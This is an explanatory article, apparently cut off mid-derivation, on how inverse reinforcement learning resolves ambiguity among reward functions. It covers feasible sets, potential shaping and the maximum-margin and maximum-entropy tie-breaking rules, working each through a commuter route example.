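# How reward inference chooses among equally good explanations, and what each choice assumes about human values

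## Why the same behaviour fits many reward functions

Reward inference is the attempt to work out what a person wants from their behaviour or stated preferences. It produces a reward function, which is a rule that gives a number to each situation and action, so that a higher total means a better outcome for that person. Engineers use reward inference when they cannot write such a rule by hand. For example, demonstrating good driving is far easier than listing everything that makes it good. Biologists have used the same methods to study animals, and economists have long inferred preferences from choices.

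Many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well. A method that returns only one of them must therefore use something besides the behaviour to choose it.

### States, policies and rewards

Most work on reward inference describes the world as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states (for a commuter, being at home, on the platform or at the office), a set of actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. A policy gives the action an agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. The reward function R assigns a number to every step.

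Later rewards count for less. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets how much less, so that the total for a whole course of events is

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total. The value of a state is the highest expected total an agent can get starting from there. The optimal value of an action, written Q\*(s, a), is the expected total from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

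Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function given a policy or a record of behaviour. It reverses reinforcement learning, which looks for a good policy given a reward function. Russell (1998) posed the problem under that name in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, but the question is older. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace it to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control could recover the cost function behind it, and to economists of the 1970s who tried to infer utility functions from observed decisions.

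*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented the first algorithms for inferring rewards and clearly described a problem it called degeneracy, in which a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. One of these is the reward function that is zero everywhere. Under it, every policy earns zero, so whatever the person did was optimal. It therefore fits a surgeon's career or a chess champion's games perfectly, even though it implies that the person does not care what happens.

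The zero reward satisfies even a precise definition of optimality. For rewards that depend only on the state, Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derive this condition: the observed action must lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. If the reward is zero everywhere, all states are equally valuable, so the condition holds. Excluding the zero reward doesn't help much. Cao and colleagues mention another solution, which gives a positive reward for each action the person took and zero for any other. If the positive reward is the same in every state, this reward function also makes the behaviour optimal, and its explanation is that the person wanted to behave that way.

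### Three models of how wants become actions

Inferring wants from actions requires an assumption about how wants produce actions, called the behaviour model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat three behaviour models as standard because most IRL algorithms use one of them.

The simplest model of how a person acts is perfect optimisation, which Ng and Russell's paper uses. In this model, the person's policy has the highest possible expected total reward under their reward function.

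Under the second model, maximum causal entropy, the person maximises the expected total of reward plus a bonus for unpredictability. The bonus at each step is λ times the entropy of the person's choice probabilities. Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are. It is zero if the person always does the same thing and highest if every action is equally likely. A large λ makes the probabilities more even, and as λ shrinks towards zero the person's behaviour approaches perfect optimisation. Skalse and Abate offer a reasonable defence of the bonus, though it sounds odd to say that people like being random. Suppose a route with several changes is slightly quicker than the direct train, provided the traveller catches every connection. Someone who sometimes makes mistakes may sensibly take the direct train, and the entropy bonus roughly captures this preference for plans that still work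 after a mistake.

The third model, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of an action rise with its optimal value:

probability of a in state s ∝ exp(Q\*(s, a) / β)

Here β sets how noisy the person's choices are. If two actions have optimal values 2 and 1, a person with β = 1 takes the better one about 73% of the time, and a person with β = 0.5 takes it about 88% of the time. For a single choice, this model is the same as the entropy model. The two differ over sequences of choices, because Q\* is calculated as if the person will act perfectly from the next step onwards, while the entropy model accounts for the person's later randomness.

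All three behaviour models are crude. Skalse and Abate point to evidence that people discount the future differently from the pattern above and are often sensitive to risk. The behaviour model also adds ambiguity, since a clumsy person with ordinary tastes can act just like a skilful person with strange ones. For now, we assume the model is correct and known.

### The feasible set

Even an observer who knows a person's policy exactly cannot identify their reward function from it. The feasible set is the set of all reward functions that fit the evidence exactly under the assumed behaviour model. For a perfect optimiser, *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) defines it as every reward function under which the person's policy earns as much as the best policy would. The paper credits the idea of studying the whole set, rather than one member, to work by Metelli and colleagues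 in 2021. The set has infinitely many members however many demonstrations there are, so the problem is different from having too little data.

What do the members look like? Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, give explicit formulas for the case where the person visits every state. All three behaviour models share one shape. Choose any number V(s) for each state, then set

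r(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (expected V of the next state) + g(s, a)

Only the last term depends on the behaviour model:

| Behaviour model | g(s, a) |
|---|---|
| Perfect optimisation | 0 for actions the person takes; any number that is zero or negative for the rest |
| Maximum causal entropy | λ log π(a given s) |
| Boltzmann rationality | β log [π(a given s) / probability of the likeliest action in s] |

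In the table, π(a given s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s. The numbers V are the values of the states, which under the entropy model include the bonus. Behaviour does not constrain these values. An observer can set the value of being at the office to 3 or 3,000 and still find a reward function that fits, because the formula adjusts the immediate rewards to compensate.

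Behaviour gives some information about g, which compares the actions within a state. How much it gives depends on the model. If a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes one action 80% of the time and another 20%, the second must be worse by exactly log 4 (about 1.39). If a perfect optimiser never takes the second action, that action may be worse by any amount or equally good.

Cao and colleagues show the same for the entropy model by counting unknowns. With n states and k actions, a reward function is a list of n × k numbers. The choice probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, and n remain free. With ten states and four actions, there are 40 unknowns, and the policy supplies 30 independent numbers, which leaves 10 free. Perfect optimisation narrows the reward even less, because the feasible set has as many dimensions as the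 whole space of reward functions, whereas the noisy models leave a set with fewer dimensions.

Under the noisy models, a person who makes mistakes reveals more about their reward function than a person who makes none, because the frequency of a mistake indicates how much reward it loses. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also argues against citing constant rewards, such as zero, as proof that IRL is hopeless. Under the entropy model, a person with a constant reward would pick actions uniformly at random, so a constant reward cannot explain more purposeful behaviour. But the extra information is only as reliable as the noise model, and if people's errors follow some other pattern, the figure of 1.39 is wrong despite its precision.

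### Where the freedom comes from

Several different changes to a reward function leave behaviour as it was, and it is worth seeing each at work.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the ranking of policies, unless the person can end the task. With γ = 0.9, an extra 5 points per step raises every policy's total by 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50. But if the person is in a maze and the points stop when they leave, the extra 5 points per step give them a new reason to stay.

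Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves a perfect optimiser's choices unchanged. A person who values two trains at 4 and 3 takes the same train as a person who values them at 40 and 30. Under the noisy models, people choose the better option more consistently when the difference in reward is larger, so an observer who knows the noise level can detect the scaling. If the noise level is unknown, the scaling can't be detected, because multiplying both the rewards and the noise level by ten produces the same choices.

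Potential shaping is less obvious. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that one can pick any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

without changing which policies are optimal. To see why, add up the extra terms along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

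[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The +γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the +γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the matching term in the third, and so on. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. As T grows, γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the person started, which no action can change. If the sequence of steps ends, the sum is still −Φ(s₀), provided the final state has potential zero.

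Suppose a commuter walks from home through a park to the office, where the journey ends. The park has potential 5, the other two places have potential 0, and γ = 0.9. Entering the park now adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward. Leaving it subtracts 5, which is discounted to 4.5 because it comes one step later. The two changes cancel, so the total discounted reward for the walk is the same as before. But anyone who read the new reward function literally would conclude that the commuter likes entering the park and dislikes leaving it.

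Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other addition to the reward can change the best policy in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this to cases where the designer already knows some facts about how the environment works. Potential shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policy only if the discount factor stays the same, because the terms no longer cancel with a different γ. The free numbers V in the feasible-set formulas are also a form of potential shaping, since setting Φ = −V makes the two expressions match when averaged over next states. Adding a constant to the reward is the special case where Φ is the same in every state. This explains the maze, because a final state must have potential zero and a nonzero constant Φ breaks this condition.

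If the reward can depend on where a step ends, even more reward functions fit the same behaviour. Suppose a bus is on time half the days. One reward function gives 4 for an on-time ride and 0 for a late one, and another gives 2 for either. Both make boarding the bus worth 2 on average, so both predict the same boarding. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) identifies this ambiguity as separate from potential shaping. If the bus becomes more punctual, the first reward function values boarding more than the second does, so their predictions can differ.

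Finally, little can be inferred from behaviour about the reward in states the person never visits. If a perfect optimiser always takes the train and never goes to the ferry terminal, the reward there could have any value too low to make the trip worthwhile. If no sequence of actions leads to a state, its reward could have any value at all. Under the noisy models, the person eventually tries every action, so this ambiguity remains only for unreachable states.

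### A commuter and an assistant

A small example reduces the problem to two feature weights, w_q and w_t, which measure how much quiet and time saved count toward the commuter's reward. Each route to work has a score on both features, and its reward is the weighted sum w_q × quiet + w_t × time saved. Route A scores (3, 1), so it is quiet but saves little time. Route B scores (1, 2). The commuter always takes A.

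Under perfect optimisation, this means A is worth at least as much as B:

3w_q + w_t ≥ w_q + 2w_t, or more simply 2w_q ≥ w_t

Every pair of weights that satisfies the inequality is in the feasible set, and more mornings with the same two routes will not remove any of them. Suppose an assistant must now choose a route for the commuter in another town. The options, E = (1, 0) and F = (1, 3), are equally quiet, but F is faster. The difference in reward between them is 3w_t, so which route is better depends on the sign of w_t.

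| Weights (w_q, w_t) | A | B | E | F | Better of E and F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | F |
| (1, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | E |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| (−1, −3) | −6 | −7 | −1 | −10 | E |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | tie |

All five rows fit the evidence. The first describes someone who likes quiet and likes saving time. The second describes someone who likes quiet but prefers a longer ride, perhaps to read. The fourth describes someone who dislikes both features and chooses A because it is less bad. The assistant could choose either E or F without contradicting the evidence.

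On routes A and B alone, the first two rows differ only in scale and a constant, since multiplying 4 and 3 by 3 and then subtracting 10 gives 2 and −1. Behaviour cannot reveal changes of this kind. They do no harm as long as A and B are the only routes, but the two reward functions rank E and F in opposite orders.

A noisy behaviour model narrows the set of reward functions that fit the behaviour, but still leaves more than one. If the commuter takes A on nine mornings out of ten and the noise level is fixed at 1, then 2w_q − w_t must equal log 9, about 2.2, and the half-plane of possible weights shrinks to a line. That line includes both (1.6, 1), which favours F, and (0.6, −1), which favours E.

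### Tie-breaking rules and the assumptions they carry

Downstream use means whatever somebody does with the inferred reward function: imitating the person, planning in a new environment, comparing policies, measuring welfare, or adding one person's rewards to another's. Skalse and colleagues observe that ambiguity is harmless for a particular use if every reward function that fits the evidence leads to the same result. It is harmless for predicting whether the commuter will take A or B tomorrow, but not for choosing between E and F. Economists met the same distinction in the 1970s, when Robert Lucas, whom Cao and colleagues cite, criticised models that captured how people behaved under existing policy and so could not predict how they would behave once the policy changed.

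When the feasible reward functions would lead to different results in the intended use, some principle has to select or weight them. Any such principle is a tie-breaking rule. Ng and Russell favoured reward functions that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies. A rule can also be a by-product of engineering, as when a program returns the first reward function it finds that fits the behaviour.

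Recent methods still differ in whether they select a single reward function. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) studies crowds so large that each member responds only to the average of the others. It selects the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the expert's long-run statistics, and calls the result the "least biased explanation of the data". *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) keeps the whole set of feasible reward functions and tries to shrink it by combining the constraints from several imperfect demonstrators.

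Most people who look at E and F will say that the assistant should obviously take F, because they assume that saving time is never bad (w_t ≥ 0). They are probably right about most commuters, but the assumption comes from what they know about commuters in general, not from the mornings on route A. Two people with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) will both always take A, so a method that uses only their choices between A and B must give the assistant the same instruction for both, and that instruction will be wrong for one of them.

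In this sense, a tie-breaking rule assumes that people have values for which it gives the right answer in the use at hand. The designer's reasons for adopting the rule don't change that assumption. A designer may require w_t ≥ 0 out of a conviction about commuters, or because the software handles only non-negative weights, and the reader who likes a long ride ends up on the fast route either way. The assumption does change with the use. If the only task is to predict tomorrow's choice between A and B, requiring w_t ≥ 0 assumes nothing about either commuter, because both will take A.

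## Maximum margin: assuming the chosen option wins clearly

The oldest tie-breaking rule in IRL selects the reward function with the widest margin, which is the gap by which the observed behaviour beats its alternatives. This excludes the zero reward, whose margin is always zero, whenever another reward function has a positive margin. Finding the widest margin is also a convex problem, so a solver can't get stuck on an answer that is only better than its neighbours. The rule also supports imitation methods with proofs that the imitator will get almost as much reward as the person it copies, even if nobody learns what that person wanted.

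### Ng and Russell's linear programme

Ng and Russell's algorithm takes a known policy in a known environment. In each state, it compares the value of the person's action with the value of the next-best action. It then looks for the reward function R that maximises

(sum over states of the gap between the two values) − λ × (sum over states of |R(s)|)

The person's action must be optimal in every state, and no reward may exceed a fixed size. Without that cap, the gaps could grow without limit, because multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every gap by ten. For a fixed policy, the value of each state is a weighted sum of the rewards, so the problem is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly.

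The λ term penalises large rewards and favours sparse reward functions, in which many rewards are exactly zero. Martin justifies the penalty in lecture slides by arguing that small rewards are more natural.

The choice of λ matters even for the commuter, who always takes route A = (3, 1) over route B = (1, 2). The difference between the routes is (2, −1), so with weights capped at 1 the programme maximises

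2w_q − w_t − λ(|w_q| + |w_t|)

If λ is below 1, the answer is (1, −1), which describes a commuter who likes quiet and dislikes saving time. Between 1 and 2 it is (1, 0), which describes a commuter who doesn't care about saving time. Above 2 it is (0, 0), the zero reward that the rule was meant to exclude. We can't tell from the commuter's mornings which λ to use.

When an observer has only sampled journeys, not a full policy, Ng and Russell write the reward as a weighted sum of features, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. If no reward function of that form makes the person's behaviour optimal, they replace the strict requirement of optimality with a penalty for violating it, which Parr (2024) covers in *Learning From Observing Behavior*.

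### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the margin to imitate an expert. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so a policy's expected total reward is w · μ, where w lists the weights and μ lists the expected discounted total of each feature under that policy. Two policies with the same μ earn the same reward whatever the weights are, so an imitator only has to match the expert's μ to earn the same reward as the expert.

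Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick a policy at random and compute its μ.
2. Find the weights, of Euclidean length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most a small number ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the same calculation that a support vector machine uses to separate two groups of points. When the algorithm stops, some mixture of the policies has a μ within ε of the expert's. To follow the mixture, the agent draws one policy at random at the start and keeps to it. This is awkward for a task like driving, but *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) shows how to convert the mixture into a single ordinary policy with the same expected reward.

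The guarantee takes one line. For any weights w of length at most 1,

|w · μ(imitator) − w · μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(imitator) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε

The imitator therefore does almost as well as the expert under every reward function of bounded size, including the true one. The number of demonstrations needed grows slightly faster than the number of features.

In a driving simulator, one of the researchers demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, including one that involved hitting as many cars as possible. The learned policies reproduced all five.

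The guarantee holds only in environments where the imitator can match the expert's features. In the commuter's home town, an assistant that takes A matches them exactly. In the other town, the routes are E = (1, 0) and F = (1, 3), and no mixture of them gives the expert's (3, 1). The closest is (1, 1), which the assistant gets by taking F one day in three. This is still a distance of 2 from the target. The compromise also makes little sense, whether the commuter likes or dislikes saving time.

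### Wider margins for worse mistakes

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, wanted robots to plan routes across maps they had never seen, so matching features on one map was not enough. Their method learns weights from example routes and then plans with those weights elsewhere. It looks for the smallest weights that satisfy, for every other route,

w · (features of the demonstrated route) ≥ w · (features of the other route) + loss − slack

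Finding the smallest weights for a fixed margin is equivalent to finding the widest margin for a fixed size of weights. *Learning from Failures* (2025), which applies IRL to language models, points out that a constant margin such as 1 is arbitrary because rescaling the weights also rescales the margin.

The loss measures how different the other route is from the demonstrated one. A simple version counts the places that the planner visits and the teacher did not. The demonstrated route must beat the other route by a margin that grows with this difference. The slack lets the solver violate the inequality in exchange for a penalty, which helps when the teacher makes mistakes. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that if no weights make a flawed expert beat every alternative, Abbeel and Ng's step 2 may return zero weights and a zero margin, but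 with slack the solver can still return an informative answer.

Ratliff and his co-authors tested the method on satellite images. After training on a single example route, the planner followed roads in a new region if the example had followed a road, and kept to the trees if the example had done that. They also trained a classifier to predict the teacher's next step directly. Its accuracy was usually 70 to 85%, but its full routes matched the teacher's poorly.

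One of the method's assumptions about values comes from its planning software, which needs every step to have a positive cost. To meet this requirement, the method sets to zero any weight that would make terrain attractive. It therefore cannot represent a driver who goes through the forest because they enjoy it, and can at most describe them as a driver for whom crossing the forest has a low cost.

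### The commuter's weights under three limits

Every version of the rule has to limit the size of the weights, and there are several ways to measure size. For the commuter, the margin of A over B is 2w_q − w_t. Three common limits give three answers:

| Limit on the weights | Selected (w_q, w_t) | Margin of A over B | Reward of F minus E | Assistant takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length at most 1 | (0.89, −0.45) | 2.24 | −1.34 | E |
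| Sum of absolute weights at most 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | either |
| Largest absolute weight at most 1 | (1, −1) | 3 | −3 | E |

Under the Euclidean limit, the margin is widest when the weights point in the same direction as the difference between the routes, (2, −1). Under a limit on the sum, all the weight goes to quiet, the feature with the largest difference. Under a limit on only the largest weight, each feature gets the full weight of 1, with the sign of its difference.

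Under the first and third limits, the commuter takes the slower route even though it is no quieter. Under the second, the two routes are equally good. None of the three favors the faster route, which most people would consider the obvious answer.

Abbeel and Ng's theorems assume that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, but the algorithm in the same paper uses the Euclidean limit. This difference is harmless for their purpose, because any weights that satisfy the first limit also satisfy the second. It would matter to someone who wanted to use the weights to choose between E and F.

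### Testing the assumptions

Maximum margin assumes that a choice reflects a strong preference. Suppose the commuter's true weights are (1, 1.9), so they care about saving time almost twice as much as about quiet. A is then worth 4.9 and B is worth 4.8, so a perfect optimiser takes A every morning, even though the margin is only 0.1. Maximum margin never selects these weights, because it selects the weights that give the widest gap and this gap is nearly the narrowest possible. In the other town, the assistant therefore takes E, which is worth 1 to this commuter, over F, which is worth 6.7.

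A teacher who wants to show a robot what good driving looks like will probably choose clear examples, so a wide margin is a reasonable guess. Gammelli and colleagues describe margin methods as highly effective when a single reward function is clearly better than the alternatives. Everyday behaviour gives less support for the assumption, because people often choose between options they find about equally good, and an observer who sees only the choice can't tell how close the options were.

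The rule also treats whatever a person gave up as worthless or disliked. In the table, the weight on saving time is zero or negative under every limit, only because A saves less time than B. The inference gets worse as the person gives up more. Suppose route B were faster, scoring (1, 4), and the commuter still took A. Most people would infer that the commuter values quiet a great deal, since they gave up so much time for it. But the difference between the routes is now (2, −3), and with a limit on the sum of absolute weights, the rule selects (0, −1), which describes a commuter who is indifferent to quiet and takes A because it is slow.

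Adding alternatives can correct the sign, though for a strange reason. Suppose we add a route C = (2, 0) to the original pair, which is noisier than A and saves less time, and the commuter still takes A. The Euclidean answer (0.89, −0.45) still fits this choice, since A beats C by 0.45 under it. But C is now the closest competitor, and maximizing the narrowest gap gives (0.89, 0.45), under which A beats both B and C by 1.34. The assistant switches from E to F because of an untaken route that is worse than A on both features.

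A loss like the one Ratliff et al. use can switch it back. Suppose C shares most of its stops with A and has a loss of 1, while B runs through another part of town and has a loss of 3. The smallest weights that satisfy both inequalities without slack are (1.33, −0.33), and the assistant takes E again. If both routes have a loss of 1, the weights are (0.67, 0.33), and the assistant takes F. The commuter's apparent attitude to saving time therefore depends on how many stops two bus routes share. Measuring time in different units can also change the answer, because the method is sensitive to the scale of the features.

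Defenders of margin methods can reply that the guarantee covers imitation, not the recovered weights. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* supports this reading by treating the weights as a classifier that distinguishes the learner's behaviour from the expert's. Once the two are indistinguishable, the classifier has served its purpose. Abbeel and Ng state that their theory "makes no guarantee about any set of weights" it finds, although they add that the weights in their driving experiment generally make intuitive sense.

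The reply is correct about imitation, but the driving experiment shows why the restriction to imitation matters. In one style, the demonstrator drove in the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The weights behind the learned policy were 0.81 for the middle lane, −0.28 for the left lane, −0.51 for the right lane and about −0.01 for the grass on either side. The policy stayed in the middle lane, as it should. But if the middle lane were closed, driving on the grass would score higher by these weights alone than driving in either of the other lanes, a preference that nothing in the demonstrated style called for. The weights depend partly on which policies the algorithm had already tried, starting with a random one.

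Ratliff and colleagues can't rely entirely on the same reply, because their planner uses the weights on new maps. They describe their method as "agnostic" about whether a real reward function lies behind the behaviour, and they judge it by the routes it produces. They also prove that the average mismatch shrinks over a series of new maps if the teacher shows the correct route after each attempt and a single set of weights achieves the required margins on all n maps. The total mismatch then grows roughly with the square root of n. The commuter's assistant will therefore learn from being corrected, but it may still take E on the first trip.

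The assumptions can also enter without anyone choosing them, because some gradient training of reward models drifts towards the maximum-margin answer by itself.

### Assuming the sign of each feature

In the commuter example, the trouble comes from a negative weight on saving time. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, assume that none of the unknown weights is negative and that they add up to one. This requires the designer to define each feature so that more of it is never worse.

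Their method is a game between two players. One picks a policy, and the other picks the weights that make this policy do as badly as possible compared with the expert. The solution is the policy with the best worst case. It does at least as well as the expert under every permitted set of weights, up to a small error, and it can do better. Abbeel and Ng's imitator stays close to the expert's performance, so it does almost as well as a good expert and, in Syed and Schapire's words, "almost as badly" as a poor one.

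They compared the methods in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road:

| | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad demonstrator | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method | medium | 0 | 0 |

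The improvement comes from the designer's assumption that collisions are bad. Without any demonstrator, the method produced the same results: medium speed, no collisions and no time off the road. Syed and Schapire advise designers who are unsure of a feature's sign to include both the feature and its negative. The method then goes back to copying the expert and can no longer do better.

For the commuter, this means w_t can't be negative, so the assistant takes F even for the reader who likes a long ride. The reader's choices can't correct the mistake, because the model contains no weights that describe that reader. Few people would object to overruling a driver who hits cars, but the same assumption is much less justified when it overrules a commuter who wants to finish a chapter.

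### Beating a baseline known to be bad

A 2026 version of the rule compares the demonstrators with one bad policy instead of with every alternative. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* starts from the reward functions under which each demonstrator falls short of the best policy by no more than a declared amount. From these it selects one that maximises

(average reward of the demonstrators) − (reward of the baseline policy)

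The baseline is a policy that the designer knows or assumes is much worse than the demonstrators. The paper suggests using the pretrained model, before fine-tuning, for language models, and a policy that picks actions uniformly at random when there is no natural baseline. A constant reward gives the demonstrators and the baseline the same total, so the rule excludes it whenever another feasible reward function separates them. Several reward functions may still tie for the widest gap.

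This suits imperfect demonstrators, who only need to beat the baseline. The paper tested it in a grid world with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. With a single demonstrator, the truly optimal policy scored on average 0.389 below the best possible score under the learned reward. With 20 demonstrators, this shortfall fell to 0.043, while a maximum-entropy method's shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. In a second test, a small language model learned from five demonstrators who could each use one of five arithmetic tools. The correct answer received a higher learned score than a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. These comparisons test the declared limits and the baseline together, so they don't show how much the baseline contributed.

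Choosing a baseline assumes that the demonstrators' differences from it are, on balance, improvements. Suppose the demonstrators' answers are both more accurate and longer than the pretrained model's. The designer knows the extra length was accidental, but the inference method doesn't have that information, so the inferred reward can favor both accuracy and length.

In the commuter example, the inferred weights and the assistant's choice depend on which policy is named as the bad one, even though the commuter takes A every morning in all three cases. Under the same Euclidean limit, if the bad policy is "always take B", the widest gap gives weights of (0.89, −0.45), and the assistant takes E. If it is "always take C", the weights are (0.71, 0.71), and the assistant takes F. If it is a random choice among A, B and C, the weights are (1, 0), and the assistant is indifferent.

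## Maximum entropy: assuming mistakes shrink as stakes grow

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) pointed out that maximum margin works badly for inconsistent people, whose behaviour may leave no margin to widen. They also pointed out that when a demonstrator is imperfect, many mixtures of policies have the same feature averages, and Abbeel and Ng's feature matching gives no reason to prefer one mixture to another.

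The maximum entropy alternative first selects a probability distribution over what the person might do, and the reward function comes out of that calculation.

### Committing to nothing beyond the averages

Suppose a commuter has three routes, with quiet scores of 3, 2 and 1, and an observer knows only that the commuter's average score is 2.5. Many distributions fit that average, including these three:

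| Route with quiet 3 | Route with quiet 2 | Route with quiet 1 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 |
| 75% | 0% | 25% | 0.56 |
| 61.6% | 26.8% | 11.6% | 0.90 |

The first row implies that the commuter never takes the noisiest route, and the second that they never take the middle one. The average supports neither claim. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed the principle of maximum entropy in 1957. It selects the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the average, which here is the third row. Ziebart and his co-authors apply the principle to whole paths through an environment, and describe the result as "no more committed to any particular path than this constraint requires".

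Another argument for the third row concerns prediction. Suppose a forecaster gives each route a probability, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the route the commuter took. If the forecaster uses the third row, the average penalty is 0.90, whichever matching distribution is the true one. Every other forecast has a higher average penalty in its worst case. With the first row, the penalty is infinite if the commuter ever takes the noisiest route. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) proves a version of this result for sequences of actions, building on work by Grünwald and Dawid.

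This is a strong argument for the forecast, but it applies only to the routes that produced the averages. It doesn't yet show what the commuter would do in another town.

### How averages become feature weights

Let pᵢ be the probability of path i, fᵢ its list of features, and f̄ the person's observed feature averages. The problem is to maximise the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, given that Σ pᵢfᵢ = f̄ and that the probabilities add up to one. Lagrange's method multiplies each constraint by an unknown number, called a multiplier, and adds it to the objective:

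L = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + w · (Σ pᵢfᵢ − f̄) + μ(Σ pᵢ − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each pᵢ is zero:

−log pᵢ − 1 + w · fᵢ + μ = 0

Solving for pᵢ gives

pᵢ = exp(w · fᵢ) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(w · fᵢ) over all paths and makes the probabilities add up to one. In the example with three routes, w is 0.83.

The multipliers' only purpose was to enforce the averages, but w · fᵢ has the form of a reward, with w as the feature weights. If we read it as a reward, equally good paths are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e, or about 2.7. A mistake that loses 1 unit of reward is therefore about 2.7 times rarer than the better choice, and a mistake that loses 5 units is about 148 times rarer. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it only "(somewhat) justified" to read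 the multipliers as reward weights. They base this reading on the resemblance between the equations for the resulting policy and those for ordinary optimal planning, with a softened maximum.

To find w, a program starts with a guess and calculates the feature averages it implies. It raises the weight of any feature whose observed average is higher than that, lowers the others, and repeats until the averages match. The same procedure finds the weights that make the observed behaviour most probable, so maximum entropy and maximum likelihood give the same answer here. Once the averages match, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for imitators applies. Gleave and Toyer add that the likelihood version also works with a neural network in place of the weighted sum. The entropy argument doesn't cover that case, but they report that the method still seems to do well.

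The 2008 paper tested the method on taxis in Pittsburgh. Its data came from 25 drivers over 12 weeks and covered more than 100,000 miles, on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The features were 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. After training on a fifth of the usable trips, the researchers predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points:

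| Method | Average share of the route predicted | Trips with at least 90% predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann rationality | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The gains are modest but statistically significant. The test trips came from the same drivers in the same city, so the results are much stronger evidence for the model's forecasts than for its reward weights.

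### When the outcome is partly luck

A driver who chooses a road ends up on that road, but many actions have uncertain results. The entropy of a path is then the sum of the entropy from the person's choices and the entropy from randomness in the world. Maximising this sum favours actions with uncertain outcomes. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the entropy from the world "bonus entropy".

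Suppose a direct train is worth 2. A route with a tight connection is worth 4 if the traveller catches it and −4 if they miss it, with even odds, so it is worth 0 on average. The obvious way to extend the 2008 formula is to multiply exp(reward) by the chance of each outcome and add the results. The direct train gets e² ≈ 7.4, and the connection gets 0.5e⁴ + 0.5e⁻⁴ ≈ 27.3. The formula therefore predicts that the traveller will gamble on the connection 79% of the time, because it treats a lucky outcome almost as if the traveller could choose it. If a traveller gambles only 12% of the time, an observer who uses this formula and already knows the values of the connection will wrongly conclude that the direct train is worth 5.3 rather than 2.

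Ziebart and his co-authors had derived their formula for random environments by assuming that chance has little effect on behaviour. Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, replaced that assumption with causal entropy, which adds up only the uncertainty in each choice given what the person knows when making it. The traveller doesn't know on the first platform whether the connection will hold, so the outcome can't influence the choice. With a noise level of 1, the best policy follows from three equations, which a program solves backwards from the last step:

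Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over the actions a

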